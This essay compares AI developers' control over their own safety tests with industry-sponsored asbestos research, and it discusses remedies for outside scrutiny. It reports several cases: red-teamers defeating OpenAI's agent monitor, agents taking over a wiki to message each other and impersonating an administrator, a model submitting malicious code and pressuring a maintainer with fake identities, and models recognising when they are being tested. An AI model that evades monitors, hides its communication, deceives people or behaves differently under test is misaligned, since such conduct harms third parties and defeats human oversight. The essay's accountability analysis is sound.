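Google DeepMind has had less outside scrutiny of this kind. The main example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer. METR examined whether agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm there, including what harmful actions they could take, why they might attempt them, and whether they would have the opportunity.

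The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report about all four. The companies approved which unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but METR says they had no editorial control. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. These terms were better for readers than those Anthropic set in November, but METR assessed four companies in a single month and could not examine any one decision as closely.

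METR has examined several parts of OpenAI's safety process. In October 2025 it published its recommendations on the danger tests for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, along with OpenAI's response to them. It also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June 2026.

In a later, more adversarial exercise, one person from METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. METR had carried out a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March and found weaknesses there too. A successful attack is clear evidence of a flaw, so these exercises don't require trust in the reviewer's overall impression, as many reviews do.

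METR also investigated a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR describes this as a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about the incident to the US Senate in September. Investigating a past incident lets reviewers study what agents actually did instead of predicting it from a test. It comes too late to prevent that incident, but it can show whether the developer's earlier tests missed something.

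Outsiders can investigate an incident only if they know about it. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it to exchange messages about their tasks, and impersonated one of its administrators. The public learned of this in September. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known for many months.

### A government tester's own incident

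The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own security tests on frontier models. During one test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute had run the test with internet access and without the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm, but as an outside tester it had allowed a dangerous model to reach people who had not agreed to take part.

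The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had behaved this way, and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that this would be harmful. A questionnaire about the model's values would therefore have been reassuring, even though the model attacked when tested.

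Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. They also said more often that they were being tested, so the institute's results can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation the models believed was real.

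## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

People have much the same reasons to be wary of a reassuring result whether it comes from an asbestos sponsor or an AI developer. Those reasons form an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The organisation in charge of the test gains from a reassuring result.
2. It controls most stages of the test.
3. Outsiders cannot repeat the test.
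4. A reassuring result therefore deserves less weight than the same result from an independent tester.

A result can deserve less weight and still be correct. METR has twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was low, while disputing other parts of the company's reports. The argument for giving such results less weight requires only that an interested party's control makes a reassuring result more likely when the product is dangerous, which can happen without anyone lying.

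Few writers have compared AI with asbestos directly. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* mentions that Jonathan Zittrain has, because both are extremely useful, invisibly embedded everywhere and hard to clean up. His comparison concerns the product, while the essay's own example is closer to the question of who controls the research. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont linked low doses of PFAS, the "forever chemicals", to enlarged livers in rats, and the company suppressed the evidence. The essay warns that evidence gathered inside AI companies may also stay private for years. It adds that anyone who picks an analogy for AI is also arguing about who should control it. The asbestos analogy favours outside control, so people who already want that may accept the analogy too quickly.

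### Who gains from a reassuring result?

Johns-Manville mined asbestos, made products from it and employed people who breathed it, so it stood to gain in every role from evidence that the dust was safe. An AI developer also gains when its model scores below a threshold for dangerous capabilities, because it can release the model sooner and with fewer safeguards.

But AI developers have more to fear from a false reassurance than asbestos executives did. An asbestos executive who ignored a warning in 1943 could expect to retire before the lawsuits came. If a developer wrongly clears a model and someone uses it in an attack the following year, the same people will probably still be running the company. They may therefore want an accurate answer for themselves, even if they would prefer to publish a comforting one. The first premise is true of both industries, but more clearly of asbestos.

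### Who controls the stages?

The table compares the Saranac experiments, from the 1936 agreement to the 1951 paper, with the usual arrangements at AI developers today.

| Stage | Saranac, 1936–51 | AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Johns-Manville's lawyer listed five questions after discussing the experiments with Gardner | The developer writes its own thresholds |
| Designing the study | Gardner | The developer's staff, with outside specialists for some tests |
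| Running it | Gardner and his laboratory | The developer's staff, and some outsiders by agreement |
| Interpreting it | Gardner and later Vorwald, though the sponsors could refuse a manuscript | The developer's staff, though outside reviewers sometimes publish a different view |
| Owning the data | The sponsors | The developer |
| Publishing | The sponsors could block or cut any article | The developer reports on its major models, and can often redact reviewers' reports |
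| Deciding what to do | Each company, in private | The developer's leaders, under a policy anyone can read |

AI developers control more of the early stages than the asbestos sponsors did. The nine companies that sponsored the Saranac research hired a scientist with his own reputation, and he reported tumours they had not asked him to look for, whereas a developer's testers are mostly its employees. But developers are more open at the later stages. The asbestos sponsors could keep an entire experiment from the public without explanation, while a reviewer such as METR can usually tell readers that a company has removed something.

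Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have an interest in demand for outside evaluators, but the developers' own frameworks support most of their list. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that outside reviewers usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer can use these contracts to influence when a review happens, what it covers and what the reviewers publish.

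The law has not yet done much to change this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluating and verifying AI. Ninety provided for self-assessment, while only 30 allowed for an independent third party, and some offered a choice between the two.

Developers have begun to give up some control voluntarily. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. One is Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

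OpenAI still set the limits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the work, and other researchers thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding. The second premise therefore holds for AI, and it holds more strongly than it did at Saranac when research is being designed and run.

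### Can outsiders repeat the test?

The asbestos companies could not have stopped anyone from repeating Gardner's mouse experiment. Chrysotile was on sale, and German researchers had used it to produce lung tumours in mice by 1941. But an outsider needed money and a reason to try, and the best reason was a set of results that the sponsors had not published. For evidence from workers, only Johns-Manville could open its X-ray files. The third premise therefore holds for the company's medical records but not for the Saranac experiments.

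How freely outsiders can test an AI model depends on how the developer releases it. Anyone can download some models and test them without restriction. Other models are available only through the company's service, where outsiders can ask questions but usually can't switch off the safeguards to see what the model could do without them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats.

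A sceptical scientist could buy chrysotile and test it, but nobody can test an unreleased AI model without its owner's consent, because the model exists only on the company's computers. Yet the danger can arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the hacking incident involving Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

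Even when outsiders take part, they seldom repeat the developer's tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework only 10 per cent for replication by third parties. The framework allowed for outside evaluators when the company needed another opinion, but did not mention having anyone redo the original evaluations. The lack of outside replication is the one premise that is clearly stronger for AI than for the Saranac experiments.

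### AI developers publish unwelcome findings

The first objection is that AI developers sometimes publish results they presumably did not want. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached its highest cybersecurity threshold. In November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for faster AI research. The asbestos sponsors made no similar disclosure of the cancer findings. After Saranac told Owens-Illinois that Kaylo dust was hazardous, the company described the product as non-toxic in a brochure.

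The announcements are a good reason to trust AI developers more than the asbestos sponsors. They show that a developer will sometimes disclose unfavorable test results, but they don't show how often.

Suppose ten models have crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, but the developer announces only three of them and reports reassuring results for the other seven. Outsiders will see three accurate warnings, and they could discover the seven false reassurances only if somebody independent checked the models that passed.

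METR's study of Anthropic's research speed was a check of this kind. METR concluded that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold almost four months before saying so. A single case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a developer can publish bad news late.

### Nobody has shown that AI developers hid a result

Nobody has produced an AI developer's equivalent of the 1948 letter requesting deletion of the tumour paragraph. OpenAI apparently took months to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki, but the takeover was an incident, not the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation.

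A doctor in 1951 could also have truthfully said that nobody had shown the asbestos companies to be hiding anything. The best-known company letters stayed private for more than 40 years. Brundage and colleagues write that public information about AI rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors could rule out a major deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two not yet feasible. But it would be unfair to treat this uncertainty as evidence against the developers, because an honest company would look the same from outside as a dishonest one.

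Studies of medical research suggest that sponsorship can shift results even when nobody fakes or hides anything, so the argument does not depend on concealment.

The most thorough evidence comes from Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in sponsored studies.

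| Outcome | Ratio | 95 per cent interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not stated |

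At a ratio of 1.27, if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Careless research does not seem to explain the difference. The reviewers found that sponsored studies were as good as others on most standard measures of quality, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment).

A company can run a trial well and still design it to favor its product, for example by comparing a new drug with a weak dose of its rival. A more innocent explanation is that companies may fund trials of products they already have good reason to think will work, in which case some of their extra successes are real. That does not explain why the conclusions of company-funded trials matched their results less often.

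The review is seriously limited as evidence about danger tests because its clearest finding is about whether products worked, while its finding about harms comes from only four papers. The interval for harms is so wide that sponsored studies could have been much more likely or considerably less likely than other studies to report a favourable result. The reviewers' search also ended in 2015.

Newer and narrower studies have similar findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone, compared with 80 per cent of jointly funded trials. Both figures are high partly because successful trials attract more citations.

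Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses studies of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry was unfavourable to the drink, compared with seven of the 19 others. If funding made no difference, all seven unfavourable studies would fall among those 19 by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

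To estimate roughly how much a reader might discount a reassuring result, suppose again that a product has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that an independent study would give a reassuring result 95 times in 100 if the product were safe and 10 times in 100 if it were dangerous. After a reassuring result, the chance that the product is dangerous would be just under 10 per cent.

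Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 is an average over safe and dangerous products, so it does not show how much more often sponsored studies pass dangerous ones. If sponsorship multiplied the 10 by 1.27, the remaining chance of danger would be about 12 per cent. If it instead raised the total number of reassuring results by 27 per cent entirely by letting more dangerous products pass, the study would reassure about 38 times in 100 when the product was dangerous, and the remaining chance of danger would be about 29 per cent.

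On either assumption, a sponsored result still provides some evidence. But an AI developer's results could deserve less weight than a drug company's, because drug regulators can demand a company's data before they approve its product, and AI developers mostly don't face a regulator with that power.

### The Georgia-Pacific papers

Georgia-Pacific is a more recent example of a company in the asbestos industry sponsoring research. It had sold joint compound, a paste that builders use to seal the gaps between wallboards, and until 1977 some of this compound contained chrysotile, a form of asbestos. By 2005 the company faced more than 60,000 legal claims and nearly $1 billion in liability. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, the company paid 18 scientists a total of $6 million for research that might help its defence. The programme produced 13 journal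 articles.

Stewart Holm, the company's head of toxicology, ran the programme under the direction of its lawyers. He had never worked on asbestos before. The scientists recreated the old joint compound, measured how much dust it gave off and had rats breathe it.

The design of the rat experiments favoured the company. In the first, rats breathed dust for six hours a day for five days, and scientists then examined the rats' lungs. David Bernstein, the toxicologist in charge, reported that lungs exposed to chrysotile looked the same as lungs exposed to clean air. Holm acknowledged under oath that the preferred test for cancer lasts two years. Bernstein had sat on the government panel that endorsed that test. On his lawyer's advice, Holm declined to say why the company had not used the two-year test.

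Five days of exposure can't reveal a cancer that takes most of a rat's life to grow. In the second Saranac mouse study, the effect of chrysotile was still uncertain after 14 months and became clear only later. The short test did measure something relevant to Bernstein's theory that the lungs clear chrysotile too quickly for it to cause cancer. But when Bernstein and others tested man-made fibres on rats some years earlier, they chose chrysotile as the comparison substance likely to cause harm. It caused lung scarring, mesothelioma and a significant increase in lung tumours.

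The choice of question helped the company too. *Re-Creation of Historical Chrysotile-Containing Joint Compounds*, one of the 13 papers, says that nobody had studied the health effects of these particular products. That may well have been true, but scientists had studied chrysotile for decades. In the 1970s, Selikoff's group also measured the air around people sanding joint compound and found up to 12 times as many fibres as federal law allowed. The paper criticises the older measurements for reasons a careful scientist might accept, such as overloaded filters and short sampling times.

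Readers did not learn how closely Georgia-Pacific had been involved. Andrias (2013), in *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig*, wrote for a New York appeals court that two articles falsely denied any company role in the design, analysis or writing. None of the articles disclosed that a company lawyer had reviewed the manuscripts. A *Corrigendum* (2012) in *Inhalation Toxicology* had already apologised for four of the articles and added that the company commissioned the work because of lawsuits, but it did not mention the lawyer's review.

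The court held that Georgia-Pacific's communications "could have been in furtherance of a fraud". This was enough for a judge to inspect them privately, but it was not a finding of fraud. The company said it had disclosed its role and that scientists it had not chosen had peer-reviewed the studies. The editor of another journal that published two of the papers wrote that the revelations did not prove the data false.

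The false statements make Georgia-Pacific an imperfect example of bias without concealment, but the choices that helped the company most were visible to readers. Anyone who read the rat study could see that the exposure lasted five days, and a reader who knew about latency could have objected without seeing any company emails. An AI test can have visible weaknesses too, such as too few attempts or a missing tool, and readers can look for them whether or not they trust the developer.

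The number of sponsored papers can also mislead. *The Case for a Global Ban on Asbestos* argues that once scientists agree that a substance is harmful, public funders lose interest in further studies. The remaining sponsors are mostly those who want to raise doubt. A later reviewer who counts the papers may then report a new consensus that the sponsors paid for. Baur and Frank (2021), in *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests*, describe the Georgia-Pacific programme as part of a long campaign of this kind.

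Their account is strongly worded, but they acknowledge that some researchers consider it an open question how dangerous chrysotile is compared with other types of asbestos. Sponsored research can be especially effective when it starts from a real scientific dispute. John Dement of Duke University, who has testified against asbestos companies, accepts that chrysotile may be less likely than other types to cause mesothelioma, but he sees no meaningful difference for lung cancer.

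### Do AI companies gain from exaggerating the danger?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, challenges the first premise. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that scrutinises automated decision-making, he argues that tobacco companies and their imitators responded to unfavourable evidence by asking for more research. AI executives, he says, instead talk up future catastrophe, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the people who built the systems can control them.

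One of Kayser-Bril's examples is the March 2023 open letter in which Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models. He writes that none of the executives observed it. He has no direct evidence of what they intended, but talking this way could help a company that wanted lighter rules for the products it already sold.

The record mostly suggests that developers do not also exaggerate danger in their tests. If they did, they would probably declare thresholds crossed early and on thin evidence, and outside reviewers would usually find less danger than the companies had reported. But Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, although the model saved experts far more time than its predecessor had. A few months earlier, the company had reworded that threshold in a way that seems to make it harder to cross. METR also suspected that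 Anthropic had declared the research threshold crossed too late.

Some evidence fits Kayser-Bril's argument. Anthropic declared the research threshold crossed while preparing to sell shares, when rapid progress could attract investors. When novices attempted real laboratory work in a study, AI models from mid-2025 helped them much less than the models' knowledge of biology might have suggested.

A company can benefit from frightening speeches and reassuring test reports at the same time. An executive's warning that AI might someday destroy civilisation does not commit the company to anything, but a report that its current model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold may oblige it to delay a release or pay for better safeguards. Kayser-Bril's argument is about the speeches, so it does not refute the first premise, which is about the tests.

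His argument does show that a sponsor may not always want a flattering result. Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014), in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, found an example in animal research on statins, which lower cholesterol. The drugs' effect was less than half as large in company-funded studies as in independent ones. One explanation the researchers offer is that a company saves money by learning that a drug is weak before paying for human trials.

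Of the 19 company-funded studies, 18 nevertheless reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 independent studies. The sample was small, and industry was the sole funder of only three of the studies.

Readers therefore need to ask what the company stood to gain from each result. A company has little reason to invent a finding of danger that triggers expensive safeguards. But a finding of danger that mainly serves to advertise the model's power deserves some of the same suspicion as a reassuring one.

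### Secrecy that protects the public

The asbestos sponsors could not claim that secrecy protected the public, because nobody could have made a weapon from Gardner's finding that mice developed cancer after breathing chrysotile. AI developers can sometimes make that claim. If a test shows that a model can explain a difficult step in making a virus, publishing the transcript would give everyone the explanation.

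Anthropic gave two reasons for withholding information when it described its plans for outside evaluators in October. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues also accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential. The trouble is that a company can cite public safety when it mainly wants to protect its business. It helps to ask who could misuse the information, and whether the company could publish the finding without it:

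| Information | Who could misuse it | What the developer could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| A model's detailed advice on growing a virus | Someone making a weapon | The score, the comparison group and whether the model crossed the threshold |
| A prompt that defeats the safeguards | Anyone, until the company fixes the flaw | How many flaws the testers found and how many remain |
| Methods that speed up the company's research | Competitors | How much faster the research has become, as a range |
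| A score very close to a threshold | Hardly anyone | The score itself |

The research methods are the hardest case to judge. Publishing the details that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment might have sped up a dangerous race, but it would also have reduced the company's lead. The estimated speed-up of just below two, which Anthropic left out of its public report, is easier to judge. Publishing that number would not have helped anyone make a weapon or shown competitors how to copy the methods.

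Some recent contracts try to separate protecting confidential information from suppressing unfavorable findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's description of the terms for its work at OpenAI. The company may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may also tell readers how the missing material affects its conclusions. Saranac's sponsors in 1936 could block publication without giving a reason, and the laboratory had no agreed right to tell anyone that they had done so.

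The new ban on self-serving redactions will be hard to enforce when an unfavourable finding rests on confidential evidence, because OpenAI could cite confidentiality even if it also wanted to hide the finding. Apollo's right to describe the gap left by a redaction may therefore protect readers more than the ban does.

### Models can recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Mice in asbestos research may have been poor substitutes for miners, but being observed did not change how many tumours they grew. Apollo Research (2026) reported in May that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all speculated during evaluations that they might be in a test. Apollo expects the problem to become harder to detect, because more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have noticed.

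Suppose a model would do something harmful in 5 per cent of real situations, but never when it detects a test. If it detects four out of five tests, the testers will see harm in only 1 per cent of tests. Running more tests will make that figure more precise, but it will still be a fifth of the real rate.

An independent tester faces the same problem. If the model detects METR's tests as easily as it detects Anthropic's, both organisations may be falsely reassured, and their agreement will make the evidence look stronger than it is. The fourth step of the argument, which favours results from independent testers, still holds, but independence solves less of the problem for AI than it did for asbestos.

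Outsiders also need the developer's help to find out whether this has happened. One of the main methods is to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is treating the task as a possible test. Apollo points out that evaluators currently see that reasoning only if the company chooses to show it.

### A catastrophe leaves no early record

People outside the asbestos companies eventually worked out the danger from records of illness and death that no company fully controlled. The British factory inspector had reports of deaths with asbestosis, and doctors in South Africa had a cluster of patients with mesothelioma.

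A rare catastrophe, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, would leave no such record beforehand. Three years without one would be weak evidence of safety. Even if such attacks happened once a year on average, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in three years. Ruling out an average of one attack per century with the same confidence would take about 300 years without an attack, and models change far too quickly for that. Until something goes wrong, the public has to depend on tests, so it matters more who controls them.

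Other AI harms are easier to count. When agents break into a website or a model deletes somebody's files, the victims may notice within days, whereas asbestos took decades to make people ill. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes a middle group of harms that build up slowly. A hiring system that keeps ranking certain applicants a little lower may hurt many people, none of whom can prove that it was why they weren't hired. These harms resemble the lung cancers that chrysotile caused, which doctors could detect only by comparing large groups. The company that runs the hiring system may hold the best records for such a comparison.

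The same essay notes that the physics of radiation stays the same, while a small change to an AI model can alter how safe it is. Chrysotile did not change much either, so Gardner's mouse results would have been as relevant to a miner in 1963 as in 1943. A test of a model's dangerous capabilities may no longer describe the model after its next update, so a result outsiders obtain years later could be about a system nobody uses any more.

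## What would make a developer's danger tests trustworthy?

A reassuring result would deserve more weight if the company that gains from it controlled fewer stages of the test. Most proposed remedies give one or two stages to someone else. All have drawbacks, and some would not have prevented the suppression of Gardner's findings.

### A right to publish

A guaranteed right to publish takes control of publication away from the company. The 1936 agreement gave the sponsors that control with no time limit. If the Saranac Laboratory had kept the right to publish, the paragraph on mouse tumours could have appeared around 1949 despite Keasbey & Mattison's objections, and builders could have read in 1952 that Kaylo dust was dangerous. The right would probably have made no difference in 1943, when Gardner himself apparently wanted to leave cancer out until he had run a better experiment.

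*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 essay, argues that outside tests provide public accountability if the evaluator can publish the results. It also recommends giving evaluators deeper access than users will get, such as a version of the model without safety training. If evaluators can't bring out a dangerous ability with that access, users are less likely to do so.

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York don't give evaluators a general right to publish, so evaluators have to negotiate one. METR's terms with Anthropic changed from one review to the next.

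An unlimited right to publish could make public a recipe for a weapon or an unfixed flaw. Security researchers deal with a similar problem by giving a software company a deadline, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. An AI developer could likewise have a fixed period to ask for dangerous details to be removed. But a deadline doesn't help an evaluator who fears losing access next time, a risk METR has acknowledged.

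### Registering the test and the pass mark

Before running a test, a developer could give an outsider a dated plan that lists the tasks, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous. This would limit the company's freedom in interpreting the results and let anyone ask about a test it never published.

Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five reasonable tests independently has a 30 per cent chance of missing the danger. A developer that commits to one test has a 30 per cent chance of being falsely reassured. If it runs all five and then decides to rely on the most favourable result, the chance rises to 83 per cent, even if no score is faked.

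Medicine offers some evidence that registration changes results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US government-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance, only two did. Other things changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

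At Saranac, registration would have helped little with the first mouse experiment. Gardner was not looking for tumours, and a strict reader might even have dismissed those he found because they were not in the plan. Registration would have helped much more with the second experiment, because a public entry listing 360 mice, two years of exposure and a planned count of lung tumours would have prompted somebody to ask for the result by the mid-1950s. The researchers who later studied lung cancer among the Quebec miners could also have found the entry.

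The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring this for AI. Signatories are supposed to define their risk tiers in advance and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework. But a tier is much broader than a pass mark. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, it had a framework but had not said what feasibility score would count as crossing the biology threshold.

A registered plan can go out of date within months as models improve, so developers would need to be able to change it, recording the date and reason for each change. Publishing the plan in full could also spoil the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators have secrets too, such as questions they hold back so that no developer can train a model on them. Evaluators could instead publish a cryptographic hash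 of the plan, a short code computed from the document. The code reveals nothing useful about the questions, but it will no longer match if anyone later alters the document.

### Pooled money and the Health Effects Institute

If evaluators are paid from a common fund, no single company can punish them by ending a contract. The fund can also choose the questions instead of the companies. But pooling doesn't protect evaluators when all the contributors want the same answer. Nine companies pooled their money for Saranac in 1936. Thirty years later the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association launched a research institute in Montreal, and by 1972 it had spent more than $2 million on research. The institute's leading scientist denied that it was an industry initiative, but Tweedale and McCulloch found that the association's documents contradicted him.

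The Health Effects Institute, founded in the United States in 1980 to study vehicle emissions, has a better design. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pays about half of the institute's core budget, and vehicle manufacturers pay the rest. One committee of scientists chooses the studies, another reviews them, and the institute publishes the results whether or not they suit its funders.

At the end of the 1980s, American scientists were divided over the danger of asbestos in schools and offices. Speakers at a 1988 Harvard conference called the danger negligible, while those at a 1990 New York conference warned that asbestos could harm thousands of construction workers, office staff and teachers. Tweedale and McCulloch write that the two groups were too hostile to attend each other's meetings. Congress wanted an independent answer, and an offshoot of the institute, Health Effects Institute–Asbestos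 Research, reviewed the evidence. The EPA and private parties with an interest in asbestos shared the cost.

The review, *Asbestos in Public and Commercial Buildings* (1991), estimated how many people in a million would die early of cancer after different kinds of exposure:

| Exposure | Fibres per millilitre of air | Early deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|
| School containing asbestos, ages 5 to 18 | 0.0005 | 6 |
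| Public building containing asbestos, 20 years | 0.0002 | 4 |
| Work at the levels then usual in the industry, 20 years | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Work at historical industrial levels, 20 years | 10 | 200,000 |

According to these figures, an office worker faced about one five-hundredth of the danger faced by someone who worked with asbestos. Building owners therefore had a good reason to leave undamaged asbestos alone, since careless removal could release more dust than the asbestos had released in place.

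One criticism of the review is that its reassuring estimates use average air levels in buildings during ordinary use, while a caretaker who drills into an asbestos ceiling breathes in far more asbestos than that. The panel recognised that caretakers and maintenance workers faced higher exposures but had few good measurements of them. Scientists who worried about building workers could fairly object that the best-supported estimates covered the people in least danger. Peto's later figures on British building and maintenance workers suggest that this group deserved more attention, although many of those men had handled new asbestos rather than old ceilings.

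The other criticism is that the funders partly agreed, and shared funding works best when they don't. Some private sponsors stood to save a great deal if owners didn't have to remove asbestos, and in 1990 the EPA had published guidance on managing it in place. The government's half of the money therefore did less to balance the private half than it appeared to, though this doesn't make the estimates wrong.

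The institute has also reported findings that were unwelcome to industry. Industry groups disputed a Harvard study that linked fine particles in city air to early deaths, partly because outsiders couldn't see the confidential data. The institute arranged for a separate team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 that team confirmed the main finding, though vehicle manufacturers had paid for about half of the institute's work.

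A fund like this might have given Gardner the $10,000 he wanted for 500 mice, or it might have turned him down, as the publicly funded National Cancer Institute did. In 2023, several AI developers and charities set up a pooled AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. Such a fund can pay researchers to develop better tests, but it can't make a company give those researchers access to an unreleased model.

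### Evaluators the developer does not choose

A company that chooses its own evaluator influences how the evaluator designs, runs and interprets the test, even without asking for anything improper, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central pool and sent others to recheck some of the readings. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants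 then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the lottery alone might have achieved less.

Choosing a different scientist would probably not have helped at Saranac, because Gardner reported what he saw. It could have helped with the study of the Quebec miners, where the mining association hired the investigators and its lawyer assisted them. A panel's membership can matter too. Tweedale and McCulloch describe a 1973 working group at the International Agency for Research on Cancer that included industry representatives and gave a cautious view of asbestos and cancer. Three years later, a more independent group concluded that nobody could identify a safe level of exposure. New animal experiments had appeared in between, so the membership was not the only difference.

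Researchers can also lose their independence after the research is over. J. C. Wagner, who helped discover the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, received payments from Owens-Illinois, the former maker of Kaylo, from 1986 to 2001. The payments probably totaled more than $300,000, and neither he nor the company disclosed them. He later testified for manufacturers. An evaluator's past findings are therefore not enough to establish independence, and readers also need to know about later payments.

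*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that AI companies hand their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them and share the results while keeping the questions secret. The proposal is based on Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Participation is voluntary, but many manufacturers take part. The comparison is weaker for unreleased AI models, because outsiders can't buy and test them as they can a car.

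Also, few people can do this work. A pollution auditor compares a reading with a legal limit, while an AI evaluator may have to judge whether a model could help plan an attack. If an official assigned evaluators at random from a long list, many would lack the skill. Limiting the list to skilled evaluators would make it short, and many of them would have friends at the developers or hope to work there.

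### Government testing

A government can test a model with public money and compel the company to cooperate. Someone other than the developer could then run the test, interpret the results and own some of the data. In the asbestos case, the British factory inspector published cancer figures that no sponsor could block. An American agency with the power to demand Johns-Manville's X-rays could have done the study Gardner proposed in 1946.

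The UK AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, though its July 2026 incident showed that public testers can make dangerous mistakes too. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has had stronger formal powers since August 2026. It can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. The United States relies on developers' consent. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a June order under which developers may give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The agencies can't approve or block a release.

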